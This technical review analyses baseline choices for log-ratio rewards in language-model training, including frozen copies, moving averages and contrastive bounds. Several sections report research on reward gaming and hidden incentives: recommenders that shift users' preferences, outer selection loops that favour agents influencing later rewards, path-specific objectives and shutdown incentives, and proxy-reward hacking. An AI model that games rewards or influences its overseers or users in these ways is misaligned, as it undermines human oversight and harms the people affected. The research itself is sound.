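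With only one thought per context, no group mean is subtracted to cancel the baseline, and the reward multiplies the score function directly. In the letter example, the score function for w is 0.5 after the formal thought and −0.5 after the irrelevant one. Rewards of 0.693 and 0 give updates of 0.347 and 0, with an average of 0.173. If the baseline falls by five nats, the rewards become 5.693 and 5, and the updates become 2.847 and −2.5. The no-thought baseline acts here as a variance-reduction baseline, so degrading it leaves the average update at 0.173 but makes the updates vary about 15 times as much.

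A threshold, such as training only on thoughts with a positive log-ratio, has a more lasting effect. None of the four thoughts in RLP's illustration would qualify at first, but all four, including the worst, would qualify after the baseline falls by one nat. The model would then learn to write thoughts that hurt its predictions.

The baseline also affects training when a method normalises rewards across different inputs. Suppose a batch contains one thought about an easy text, with a conditioned log-likelihood of −0.2 and a baseline of −0.3, and one about a hard text, with −3.0 and −4.0. Subtracting the batch mean from the conditioned log-likelihoods gives 1.4 for the easy text's thought and −1.4 for the hard text's, so training reinforces the first. Subtracting the mean from the log-ratios, 0.1 and 1.0, gives −0.45 and 0.45, so training reinforces the second. This difference nearly disappears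 when averaged over many thoughts per text. It remains if the method also divides by the batch's standard deviation or keeps only the highest scores, because the baseline then affects how much weight each text gets.

### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, keep the direct gradient that RLP drops. Their model reads a question, writes a thought, and then has to predict the answer from the thought alone, with the question removed. The reward, as defined in the revised version of the paper, is

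R = log p(answer|c) − log p′(answer|c′),

where p′ is a frozen copy of the original model and c′ is a thought that this copy wrote about the same question. No update can change the frozen baseline, so it cannot degrade.

The baseline also cancels. Each batch contains many copies of one question, and the frozen model writes a single c′ for all of them, so the baseline shifts every reward by the same constant. The method standardises the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the constant, which shifts the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation. The frozen model still influences training through a separate penalty, which keeps the trained model's thoughts similar to those the frozen model would write.

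The loss avoids the sign trap by detaching the advantage in the score-function term and adding the direct gradient separately:

```
A    = (R - mean.detach()) / (std.detach() + eps)
loss = -logpi * A.detach() - A + 0.1 * drift_penalty
```

Detaching the mean is essential because advantages with an exact group mean subtracted always add up to zero. If the gradient also flowed through the mean and the standard deviation, the direct terms would cancel across the batch. As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation scales the direct term, so training on the answer becomes stronger when the thoughts in a batch are about equally good and the standard deviation is small. A standard deviation of 0.1 nats gives a direct gradient 20 times as large as one of 2 nats, before a cap on the overall gradient limits the difference.

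Viteri and colleagues tested the effect of the direct gradient on Llama 3.1 8B. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Starting model | Without direct gradient | With direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4 | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0 | 40.7 | 42.3 |
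| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 81.0 | 98.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 62.0 | 66.6 |

The means differ by 4.6 points, and the addition task accounts for 3.4 of them. Without that task, the means are 57.2 and 58.7. The direct gradient seems to help on some tasks but appears to have hurt on GSM8K, so the overall gain depends heavily on which tasks are averaged.

Another variant in the paper, labelled "Unnorm", averages 67.2 percent on the same five datasets. The published algorithm uses "normalized" for the reward after subtracting the frozen baseline, so this variant may be a run without the baseline. If so, the similar average is expected from the algebra, and the 7.3-point difference on MMLU would be noise between training runs, large enough to cast doubt on most of the differences in the table. The label could also mean a run without standardisation, which would be a real change to the method.

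Another variant subtracts a running average of past rewards instead of the batch mean. That average mixes rewards from different questions, so the frozen baseline no longer cancels. The variant reached 97.5 percent on addition but collapsed to zero on GSM8K and SVAMP. The frozen baseline may not have caused the collapse, since a running average also poorly predicts the reward for a particular question.

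Models that took no part in the training provide stronger evidence that the thoughts improved. Viteri and colleagues had Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 score the GSM8K answers after reading the trained model's thoughts. The scores they gave rose along with the trained model's own reward. GPT-2 is much weaker than the trained model, so it is unlikely to decode a private code hidden in the text. The thoughts from the addition task are also consistent with real improvement, since after training they consist of running totals such as "1 + 47 = 48".

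The trained model also depends on what its thoughts contain. Randomly deleting, replacing or cutting off parts of its thoughts about Wikipedia passages lowered the log-probability of the continuation. The drop was larger than for a comparison model that could still see the original passage, by 0.24 nats when a fifth of the thought was affected and by 0.98 nats when all of it was. Some of this difference follows from the design, because the comparison model can still use the passage when the thought is damaged.

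### An earlier turn as the baseline

A search agent works in turns, each consisting of a query and its results. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* rewards each turn for how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and adds a reward for the final answer. The baseline for a turn is that probability one turn earlier. It depends on what the agent has already found, so it differs between attempts at the same question and does not cancel when those attempts are compared.

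Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for the correct answer and makes two attempts, here scored in nats.

| Attempt | Probability after turn 1 | Probability after turn 2 | Reward for turn 1 | Reward for turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1.386 | 2.079 | 0.693 |

The agent in attempt B read a misleading page and then recovered. Its second turn looks far better than A's, although both attempts end at the same probability. As in baseline degradation, a low baseline makes the turn look valuable, but here the low baseline comes from text the agent gathered rather than a change in its weights, so a stop-gradient has no effect. Bad first turns aren't rewarded overall because the first turn is penalized for lowering the probability. When the rewards are added, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the difference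 between the final and initial predictions.

*A²TGPO* (2026) computes the gain from the trained model's own likelihoods, with a stop-gradient, and normalises each turn's gain against the same-numbered turns in other attempts at the same question. All attempts start from the same question, so the baseline cancels when first turns are compared. From the second turn on, the attempts have diverged and the baseline no longer cancels, so an attempt like B can receive extra credit for its recovery.

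*CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model to compute both predictions, partly so that the reward does not drift as the trained model changes. The trained weights then affect the reward only through the text the agent produces and retrieves, so the direct gradient is exactly zero and leaving it out introduces no error. Each turn is rewarded only for its own gain, so a first turn like B's gets the full penalty and no credit for the later recovery.

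*TIPS* (Xie et al.) uses a teacher model to compute the likelihoods and applies potential-based reward shaping, a standard reinforcement learning technique. Each state gets a value, called a potential, and each step is rewarded for the change in that value. The intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed, as in the table, so the added rewards do not change which strategy is best. With a Qwen 2.5 model of 7 billion weights, *TIPS* raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 11.8 percent over standard reinforcement learning.

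## Which weights should compute the baseline, and what a stop-gradient cannot stop

A stop-gradient makes the update treat the baseline as a constant, but the programmer still has to choose which weights compute it. The table compares four choices.

| Baseline computed by | Extra cost | What the log-ratio measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights, gradients stopped | one forward pass | how much c helps the model now | rises if the model forgets how to predict without c |
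| Frozen copy | one forward pass, memory for the copy | help from c plus all progress since the start | credits c with general learning |
| Moving average | the same, plus an update after each step | help from c plus recent progress | absorbs damage slowly |
| Separate model | depends on its size | help from c plus the difference in ability between the models | misjudges texts that suit one model better |

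### What changes the log-ratio

With a frozen copy, the log-ratio is the sum of two quantities:

log p_now(y|x,c) − log p_start(y|x) = [log p_now(y|x,c) − log p_now(y|x)] + [log p_now(y|x) − log p_start(y|x)].

The first bracket measures how much the model currently uses c, and the second measures how much it has improved at predicting the text without c. After ten steps with a detached baseline, the two-weight model's probability with the instruction was 0.954, and its probability without the instruction had risen from 0.25 to 0.602. The log-ratio is then 0.460 nats if the current weights compute the baseline and 1.339 nats if a frozen copy of the initial weights does. The difference of 0.879 nats comes from learning that "Dear" is common, which has nothing to do with the instruction.

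The next table shows how the log-ratio responds when the trained model's predictions change by 0.1 nats.

| Change in the trained model | Current weights | Frozen copy | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prediction with c improves | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Both predictions improve | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1, fading to 0 |
| Both predictions get worse | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1, fading to 0 |
| Only the prediction without c gets worse | +0.1 | 0 | 0, rising to +0.1 |

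The last row is baseline degradation. A frozen copy is immune to it, and a moving average only delays it. The claim by Hatamizadeh and colleagues that spurious gains fade as the average catches up therefore holds only when both predictions improve together. When only the prediction without c gets worse, catching up produces the inflation.

A baseline from a separate model behaves like one from a frozen copy, plus a constant for each text. If the separate model computes both terms, the difference in ability cancels and training can't degrade either term directly. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) rewards reasoning that makes a story's real next chapter more likely, and according to *NOVER* (2025), an extra frozen model does the scoring. Judges preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's chapters to those of the same model reasoning without this training, with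 an estimated probability of 64.7 percent. A fixed scorer can therefore work, although the reward then measures how much the reasoning helps the scorer.

### Costs

Scoring a text is much faster than generating one. *NOVER*, which rewards reasoning according to the perplexity of the correct answer, spends about 5 percent of its training time on scoring. The memory needed for a copy of the model can matter more. A copy with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, although it needs no gradients or optimiser state.

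A frozen baseline often doesn't require keeping a second copy of the model during training. If the texts come from a fixed dataset, the program can compute every baseline value in one pass before training and store one number per text. If training changes only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, switching the adapter off restores the starting model. The adapters in *NOVER* amount to about 0.4 percent of the model's weights.

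A slow moving average of the weights needs higher numerical precision than the model itself. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away relative changes smaller than about 0.2 percent. If each step moves the average only 0.1 percent of the way toward the current weights, almost every update is rounded away and the baseline barely changes. Storing the average in 32 bits avoids this but doubles its memory.

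### Testing RLP's reasons for a lagged average

After each training step, RLP updates the weights φ of its baseline by

φ ← 0.999 φ + 0.001 θ.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen baseline would end up too far from the changing model, and that a baseline with no lag would make the log-ratio "collapse toward zero and invite degenerate strategies".

The first argument holds only if the average keeps up with the model. After n steps, the starting weights still make up 0.999ⁿ of the average, a share that halves about every 693 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.999). The last column below assumes that the trained weights move in a straight line at constant speed.

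| Training steps | Share of the starting weights in the average | How far the average has followed the model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 9% |
| 693 | 50% | 28% |
| 1,180 | 31% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 68% |

The RLP ablations ran for 200 steps on 170 million tokens, so the averaged weights that computed their baseline were close to frozen. At the same number of tokens per step, the main run of 1 billion tokens would take about 1,180 steps, and the averaged weights would still be closer to the starting model than to the final one. The good results of these short runs therefore aren't evidence against freezing the baseline, nor are they evidence for it, because the baseline cancels in RLP's group-relative advantages.

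The second argument fails because only one term of the log-ratio includes the thought in its input. If both terms had the same input, comparing the model with itself would always give a log-ratio of zero. As it is, the log-ratio without lag is zero only when the thought does not change the prediction, and zero is then the right value. RLP starts without lag, since the algorithm copies the model's weights into the average on the first batch.

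The worry about degenerate strategies is a stronger reason to compute the baseline with lagged weights, because the lag delays any reward for degrading the baseline. But with a stop-gradient, a training step doesn't optimize for later rewards, so the delay matters mainly when something other than the gradient selects models by their log-ratio.

### Evidence from self-distillation

Researchers have compared copies with different lags more thoroughly in on-policy self-distillation, a neighbouring field that Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In this method, a model writes a response and then learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that sees extra information, such as the solution. The copy has the extra information and training narrows the gap between the two, the reverse of a log-ratio objective, but both methods face the same choice of weights for the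 copy.

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions for 100 steps with different schedules.

| Weights of the copy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replaced by the current weights every step | none, run stopped early |
| Replaced every 2 steps | 0.225 |
| Moving average, taking in 10% per step | 0.645 |
| Frozen | 0.697 |
| Moving average, taking in 4% per step | 0.713 |
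| Replaced every 50 steps | 0.755 |

With a new copy every step, response length reached 16,908 tokens by step 14. Intervals between 3 and 20 steps gave accuracies from 0.596 to 0.673 with no clear trend, so small differences in the table mean little. The best schedule, which replaced the copy every 50 steps, also failed in a longer run. It collapsed at step 189, and accuracy then fell to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a scheduled replacement that copied a temporarily damaged model. When they replaced the copy only after rewards had risen and response lengths were stable, accuracy reached 0.806 after 300 steps, with three replacements. The moving average that took in 4 percent per step ended at 0.713.

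Other comparisons disagree about the best choice. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a frozen copy was stable but gave weaker results than a moving average because it did not reflect what the model had learned. A moving average also gave the best final reward in *VISD* (2026), which trains models to reason about video. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a frozen copy worked best overall, and that a moving average taking in 5 percent of the current model's weights per step caused a severe collapse in safety and general ability. The same 5 percent rate also did worse than freezing in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), which attributes the result to a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident and the more confident model then becomes the next teacher.

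A frozen copy may be better when the starting model already has the ability that training should spread, such as refusing harmful requests in English, while a moving copy may be better when the model must learn something new. None of these comparisons favours a copy with no lag. *D-OPSD* (2026), which trains image generators, also reports a collapse when the current model serves as its own teacher.

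These results apply only partly to a log-ratio. In self-distillation the copy sets the target, so its errors pass directly into the trained weights, while a detached baseline at most changes how strongly each text counts. The averages also updated much faster than RLP's, at 5 percent per step, which gives a half-life of about 14 steps.

*NOVER* comes closer to RLP's schedule. It mixes 10 percent of the current weights into its scorer every 100 steps, for a half-life of about 660 steps. The scorer computes the conditioned term, which differs between responses, so it does not cancel. Without these updates, some runs produced overlong, garbled reasoning and others produced almost none. The updates made these failures much rarer, but stable training also required a reward for short, effective reasoning and a rule giving badly formatted responses no reward.

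### Drift through shared weights

Even with a stop-gradient on the baseline, updates to the conditioned prediction change the shared weights, which also changes the baseline. These updates raised the baseline in the ten-step example, but they can also lower it.

Suppose the letter model has a third weight, d, that counts only when the instruction is informal. An informal letter then opens with "Dear" with probability σ(b + d). With d = 0 and b = −ln 3, this probability is 0.25. The model now trains, with a detached baseline, on an informal letter that opens with "Hi". The gradient is −0.25 for both b and d, and one step of size 1 has these effects:

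| Probability of "Dear" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Informal instruction | 0.250 | 0.168 |
| Formal instruction | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| No instruction (baseline) | 0.250 | 0.206 |

The training was meant to produce the first change. The other two are side effects of lowering b. They worsen both predictions for a formal letter that opens with "Dear", yet raise its log-ratio from 0.693 to 0.753, even though no gradient passed through the baseline. Letters of the other kind can undo the shift, and the pressure fades as the conditioned predictions come to fit the data.

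Forgetting can have a similar effect in a large model. If every training prompt contains c, nothing in the training maintains the model's predictions without c. Ordinary training can also cause considerable forgetting, as continued pretraining did in the RLP experiments.

Small drops in prediction quality add up over long texts. If the prediction without c gets worse by 0.02 nats per token, the log-ratio of a 100-token text rises by 2 nats. With a threshold of 1 nat, a text whose information is useless would then pass the filter. Under the log-sigmoid loss, its weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.12. Forgetting can therefore change what the model trains on, even though no gradient pushes the model to forget.

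### Selection outside the gradient

Developers usually compare checkpoints from runs with different learning rates and random seeds, and keep the one that scores best. If the score is the log-ratio computed with each candidate's own baseline, this selection favours models with damaged baselines, even when the training code applies a stop-gradient to the baseline.

In the two-weight model with the baseline detached, the log-ratio peaks after one step, so choosing a checkpoint by log-ratio would discard later checkpoints whose conditioned predictions are much better. Choosing between whole runs by log-ratio would favour the run without a stop-gradient, although its gain comes almost entirely from a worse baseline.

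Selection has this effect even if the baselines differ only by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints vary independently in both terms, with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token for each. The checkpoint with the highest log-ratio will exceed the average by about 0.13 nats, and half of that will come from a worse baseline. If the standard deviation of the baselines is twice that of the conditioned predictions, the share rises to four fifths.

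*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that choosing checkpoints by a flawed proxy reward alone gave a regret, or shortfall from the best available choice, of 0.129. An estimator that also used 64 verified results reduced this to 0.028. Training on the proxy alone did more harm, raising the proxy reward to 0.959 while true accuracy on arithmetic fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318, close to the 0.3 that a model would get by always copying the suggested answer.

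Even selecting a checkpoint by accuracy overstates how well a method works. Robert and Qader point out that a widely cited self-distillation result of 43.9 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was the best score over all checkpoints. The model scored 41.1 percent at the end of training.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how an outer selection loop can bring back an incentive that the inner training lacks. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can make users easier to predict instead of predicting them better. They call an incentive hidden when it exists in the environment but the learning algorithm does not respond to it.

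One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The agent learns by policy gradient from the immediate reward only, so it should always defect, which is the intended behaviour in this test. Without an outer loop, agents almost always learned to defect.

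Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, although neither the reward nor the inner algorithm had changed.

This is partly because selection depends on results over several moves. But agents also learned to cooperate when replacement followed every move. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it tends to have a high reward when selection happens. When a policy-gradient outer loop replaced population-based training, cooperation appeared only at intervals longer than one move, as expected if this explanation is right.

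In a second test, on ordinary prediction, a model had to guess two random numbers with a mean of zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one removed the randomness of the other on the next step. The best immediate guess was zero for both. Models trained with plain gradient descent learned this guess, but under population-based training many models predicted one number less accurately, which made the other easier to predict.

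An outer loop is not always necessary. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it too considered only immediate rewards. Its past and present moves were correlated, which made cooperation look better than it was. Without a special starting condition, the agents always learned to defect.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. Cooperation fell nearly to its level without an outer loop, except with 10 agents and replacement after every move, where it reached rates of up to 20 percent. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Population-based training raised accuracy faster there but also changed users'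 interests more, and swapping environments did not noticeably reduce that change.

Both tests are tiny and have the unwanted incentive built in, so they don't show how often it matters in practice. Choosing one final checkpoint is also a much weaker form of selection than copying weights throughout training. But the mechanism needs only a score that a model's own side effects can raise, such as the log-ratio, and a procedure that keeps high scorers, such as checkpoint selection.

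For a log-ratio, the counterpart of swapping environments is to score every candidate against the same baseline. A candidate then can't raise its score by predicting worse without c. When the texts come from a fixed dataset, the shared baseline also cancels when candidates are compared, so their ranking depends only on the conditioned log-likelihood.

### Removing an incentive along one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general account of what it means to block one route to a higher score. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that part to its reward. Let S be the part of the world that the agent may freely influence and Z a part that it should not use as a means. An ordinary agent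 chooses the action a that maximises

R(S(a), Z(a)).

With a path-specific objective it maximises

R(S(a), Z(ā)),

where Z(ā) is the value that Z would have after a default action ā. The action can still change Z, but the objective gives no credit for doing so.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person stayed on the short path, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

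In the comparison with a log-ratio, a weight update is the action and the baseline is Z. A stop-gradient evaluates the update as if the baseline kept its current value. If forgetting has already lowered the baseline, later steps use the lower value, just as the agent uses a path that an accident has cleared. A frozen copy keeps the baseline at its starting value throughout, so neither deliberate nor accidental changes to the model's weights can affect the score through the baseline.

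Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition they call stability. When they reran the news recommender with 100 random seeds, path-specific objectives reduced but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Similarly, training can accidentally damage a baseline that shares weights with the conditioned prediction.

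Experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over several time steps, because nobody can observe what Z would have been after a different action. This limit matters less for a log-ratio, because anyone with a neural network's saved weights can compute the alternative baseline exactly. But the diagram must include every path. If it shows only the gradient, it omits the effect of a developer picking the checkpoint with the highest log-ratio.

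In an older proposal, an agent prepares for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. *Human Control* (2023) shows that this is a special case of a path-specific objective. *MONA* (2025) trains agents on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each action. It proves that such an agent has an incentive to control the current state and rewards but not later ones. The proof covers only the agent's own decision, so a selection loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' tests could still favour agents that influence later rewards.

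*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) questions the assumption that side effects are mostly harmless and proposes a broader definition of an incentive to influence, including some effects other definitions treat as accidental. The broader definition suits shared weights better, because a damaged baseline inflates the log-ratio whether or not a gradient targeted the damage.

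### Choosing a baseline

The right choice depends on what the baseline can affect.

1. **It affects no update.** This is the case with plain subtraction and with group-relative advantages. Compute it with the current weights, and only when logging. A second copy would use memory without changing the model.
2. **It sets weights or thresholds for a fixed dataset.** Start with a frozen copy and store its values before training. If the model later predicts the texts much better even without c, the log-ratio mostly reflects general learning, and the copy needs replacing. First check on held-out text that the predictions without c have not become worse.
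3. **It affects training on texts that the model writes itself.** A frozen copy finds these texts less likely as the model's style changes, which raises the log-ratio for reasons unrelated to c. A moving average follows the change. For a half-life of h steps the decay is 2^(−1/h), or 0.9931 for 100 steps. The half-life should be well below the length of the run, or the average will behave like a frozen copy.
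4. **It helps choose between checkpoints or runs.** Use one fixed baseline for all candidates, and reject any candidate whose accuracy without c has fallen noticeably.
5. **The aim is to measure how much information c provides.** Train a separate model to predict as well as possible without c, as Ethayarajh and colleagues do for usable information. Its remaining errors will still inflate the estimate.

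## Tying or anchoring the baseline

Some remedies let gradients flow through the baseline but limit the harm by computing the baseline from the conditioned predictions, training it on real text as well, or penalising the model for moving away from its starting point.

### A baseline made of conditioned predictions

Suppose c is one of a known set of alternatives, each with probability p(c). Leaving out the context x, the true baseline is the weighted average of the conditioned predictions:

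p(y) = Σ_c p(c) · p(y|c).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and p(y) ≥ p(c) · p(y|c). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log p(y|c) − log p(y) ≤ −log p(c).

With K equally likely alternatives, p(c) is 1/K and the log-ratio cannot exceed log K. The formal letter that opens with "Dear" scores ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for two equally likely instructions. With a separately computed baseline, the same letter could score 13.1.

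This average takes one pass per alternative, which is impossible if c can be any text. The usual solution is to draw K pairs of c and y and average over the sampled alternatives only:

log [ p(y_j|c_j) / ( (1/K) Σ_k p(y_j|c_k) ) ] = log K + log [ p(y_j|c_j) / Σ_k p(y_j|c_k) ].

The last fraction is the probability of picking the right c for y_j from the K candidates. The score is therefore log K minus the loss on a K-way multiple-choice test. Guessing scores zero on average, and perfect picking scores log K. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced this objective as InfoNCE, with a learned scoring function in place of the probabilities. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows that the objective cannot exceed log K with any such function.

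*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proved that InfoNCE never exceeds the true mutual information on average. The proof is short when the conditional probabilities p(y | c) are exact. Let m(y) be their average over the K sampled alternatives. The true mutual information and InfoNCE share the conditioned term, so the first minus the second is the average of log m(y) − log p(y). Since y is equally likely to come from any of the K alternatives, it follows the distribution m, and that average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An arbitrary wrong baseline inflates the log-ratio, but this one deflates it because the sample always includes the c that produced y.

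Leaving that c out of the average removes the ceiling and, as Poole and colleagues also show, turns the lower bound into an upper bound. With two alternatives, the baseline would then be p(y|c₂) alone, which can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

InfoNCE's estimate of mutual information also can't exceed log K. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, and propose a corrected version. This version gave the most accurate estimates but did not improve the representations that networks learned, so accurate estimation is apparently not what makes contrastive training useful.

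The choice of alternatives matters more. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to pick the true continuation of a speech recording from a set of alternatives, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify phonemes from the network's internal state. Accuracy was 65.5 percent when the alternatives came from the same speaker. It was 57.3 percent when they came from a mix of speakers and never from the current recording, probably because the network could then recognize the true continuation by the speaker's voice.

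### The ceiling limits the score, not the damage

The table shows how the log-ratio responds when two equally likely alternatives form the baseline.

| p(y\|c₁), the right one | p(y\|c₂) | Baseline | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2505 | 0.691 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.288 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00275 | 0.598 |

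Lowering the alternative can still raise the score by up to 0.405 nats even if the right prediction does not improve. Improving both predictions in proportion does not raise the score. The score is the same in the last row as in the second, although both predictions are at least 100 times worse.

The gradient does fade, however. The score's derivative is p(y|c₂) / [p(y|c₁) + p(y|c₂)] with respect to log p(y|c₁), and the negative of that with respect to log p(y|c₂). Its magnitude falls from 0.333 in the first row to 0.002 in the third.

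The effect on shared weights can be seen in the three-weight letter model, where every prediction depends on b. The table shows the result of ten steps of size 1 on a formal letter that opens with "Dear".

| | Start | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Formal instruction | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| Informal instruction | 0.250 | 0.041 |
| No instruction | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Tied baseline | 0.375 | 0.289 |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 0.288 | 0.620 |

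Of the 0.332-nat rise, 0.261 comes from the lower baseline. Most of that drop is desirable if informal letters should not open with "Dear", but it would be a fault if the opening suited both instructions. Because b is shared, the prediction without any instruction also falls, even though the objective never computes it. This fall is much smaller than the fall to 0.0035 with a separate baseline, and informal letters counteract it. At the starting point, a formal letter with "Dear" lowers b by 0.083, while an informal letter with another opening raises it by 0.100.

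### SAMI

Fränken and colleagues used a tied baseline to train language models to follow written principles. Their method, SAMI, works as follows.

1. A language model writes principles and their opposites. For dialogue, "helpful" and "harmless" and their opposites combine into four short sets of rules, called constitutions.
2. For each user query x, the program draws two constitutions, and the current model writes a response under each.
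3. The model being trained scores both responses under both constitutions, which gives a two-by-two table of log-probabilities.
4. Training raises each matching entry relative to the others in its row and column.

For C constitutions, the objective is the average over j of

½ log [ π(y_j|x,c_j) / mean_k π(y_j|x,c_k) ] + ½ log [ π(y_j|x,c_j) / mean_k π(y_k|x,c_j) ].

The left half compares constitutions for one response and is the InfoNCE bound. The right half compares responses under one constitution, and its derivation assumes that all sampled responses are equally probable overall. That assumption is doubtful when the responses differ in length, so the right half is not strictly a bound on mutual information. Both halves are at most log C, and gradients flow through every entry of the table.

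GPT-4 compared responses from a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, after three rounds of training, with those of the base model. It judged that the trained model followed the principles better in 66 percent of comparisons on helpfulness queries and 77 percent on harmlessness queries. These figures are corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate was about 70 percent. A larger Llama model, trained on 15 summary principles and allowed to reason first, won 67 percent of comparisons on five principles it had not trained on.

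Fränken and colleagues warn that too much training makes the model forget and produce "gibberish", so they train very little. Each round restarts from the base model, and the three rounds take 2, 4 and 6 gradient steps, so the final Mistral model is six small steps away from the base. A penalty for drifting from the base model did not help in early tests. The objective does not penalize gibberish, because dividing all four probabilities in the table by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. Both responses can therefore become very improbable under both constitutions without making the objective worse. The paper plots the bound and the response lengths, but neither shows whether the probabilities fell in this way.

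The reported values of the bound are hard to reconcile with its ceiling. Before training, the base model scored 1.27 on helpfulness queries and 1.91 on harmlessness queries, with no unit given. The bound can reach at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats when comparing two constitutions, as in training, and ln 4 = 1.386 nats when comparing all four in the pool, which is still below 1.91. Both scores are possible only if the evaluation used all four constitutions and measured in bits, which gives a ceiling of 2. The base model would then have been within 0.09 bits of the maximum on the harmlessness queries, where the win rate later rose most, so most of that improvement would have to be something the bound does not measure.

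### Contrastive training since 2025

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) added a SAMI-style term to reinforcement learning at a weight of 0.05. The reward depended only on the answer's format and how well the response matched its principle. They replaced the usual drift penalty with a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on two sets of principles from a broadcaster's editorial policies. The sets differed in the wording of the generated opposites. The table gives the InfoNCE bound for picking the right principle out of three, and percentage scores on GPQA, a science test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

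| Run | Bound (nats) | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 13.6 | 38.1 |
| Format reward with random noise, no principles term | 0.008 | 18.3 | 33.9 |
| Principles with rewritten opposites | 0.094 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Principles with original opposites | 0.102 | 23.7 | 24.0 |

The ceiling is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, so it did not affect these runs. The two contrastive runs have almost the same bound, but one gained 12 points on TruthfulQA and the other lost 14. The gain is also hard to interpret, because "I have no comment" counts as correct on TruthfulQA, and the better model gave that answer in the paper's example. All the GPQA scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The experiment shows that the term can run stably inside reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence that a higher bound means better behaviour.

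Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, turn the contrast into training data. According to the conference version, *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, the preferred response comes from the correct prompt and the rejected one from a different prompt. They measure the information under the base model, whose weights do not change. *InfoPO* (2025) connects the two fields in the other direction and interprets a standard preference objective as a form of InfoNCE.

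Other work uses the bound as a reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's output. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) rewards a model for zooming into an image if its later text fits that zoom better than an alternative. The reward is InfoNCE with two candidates, so it cannot exceed ln 2. The paper argues against maximising mutual information itself, because the model could earn reward by making its zooms more varied rather than more useful. The paper constructs the alternatives by hand and controls how hard they are to tell apart.

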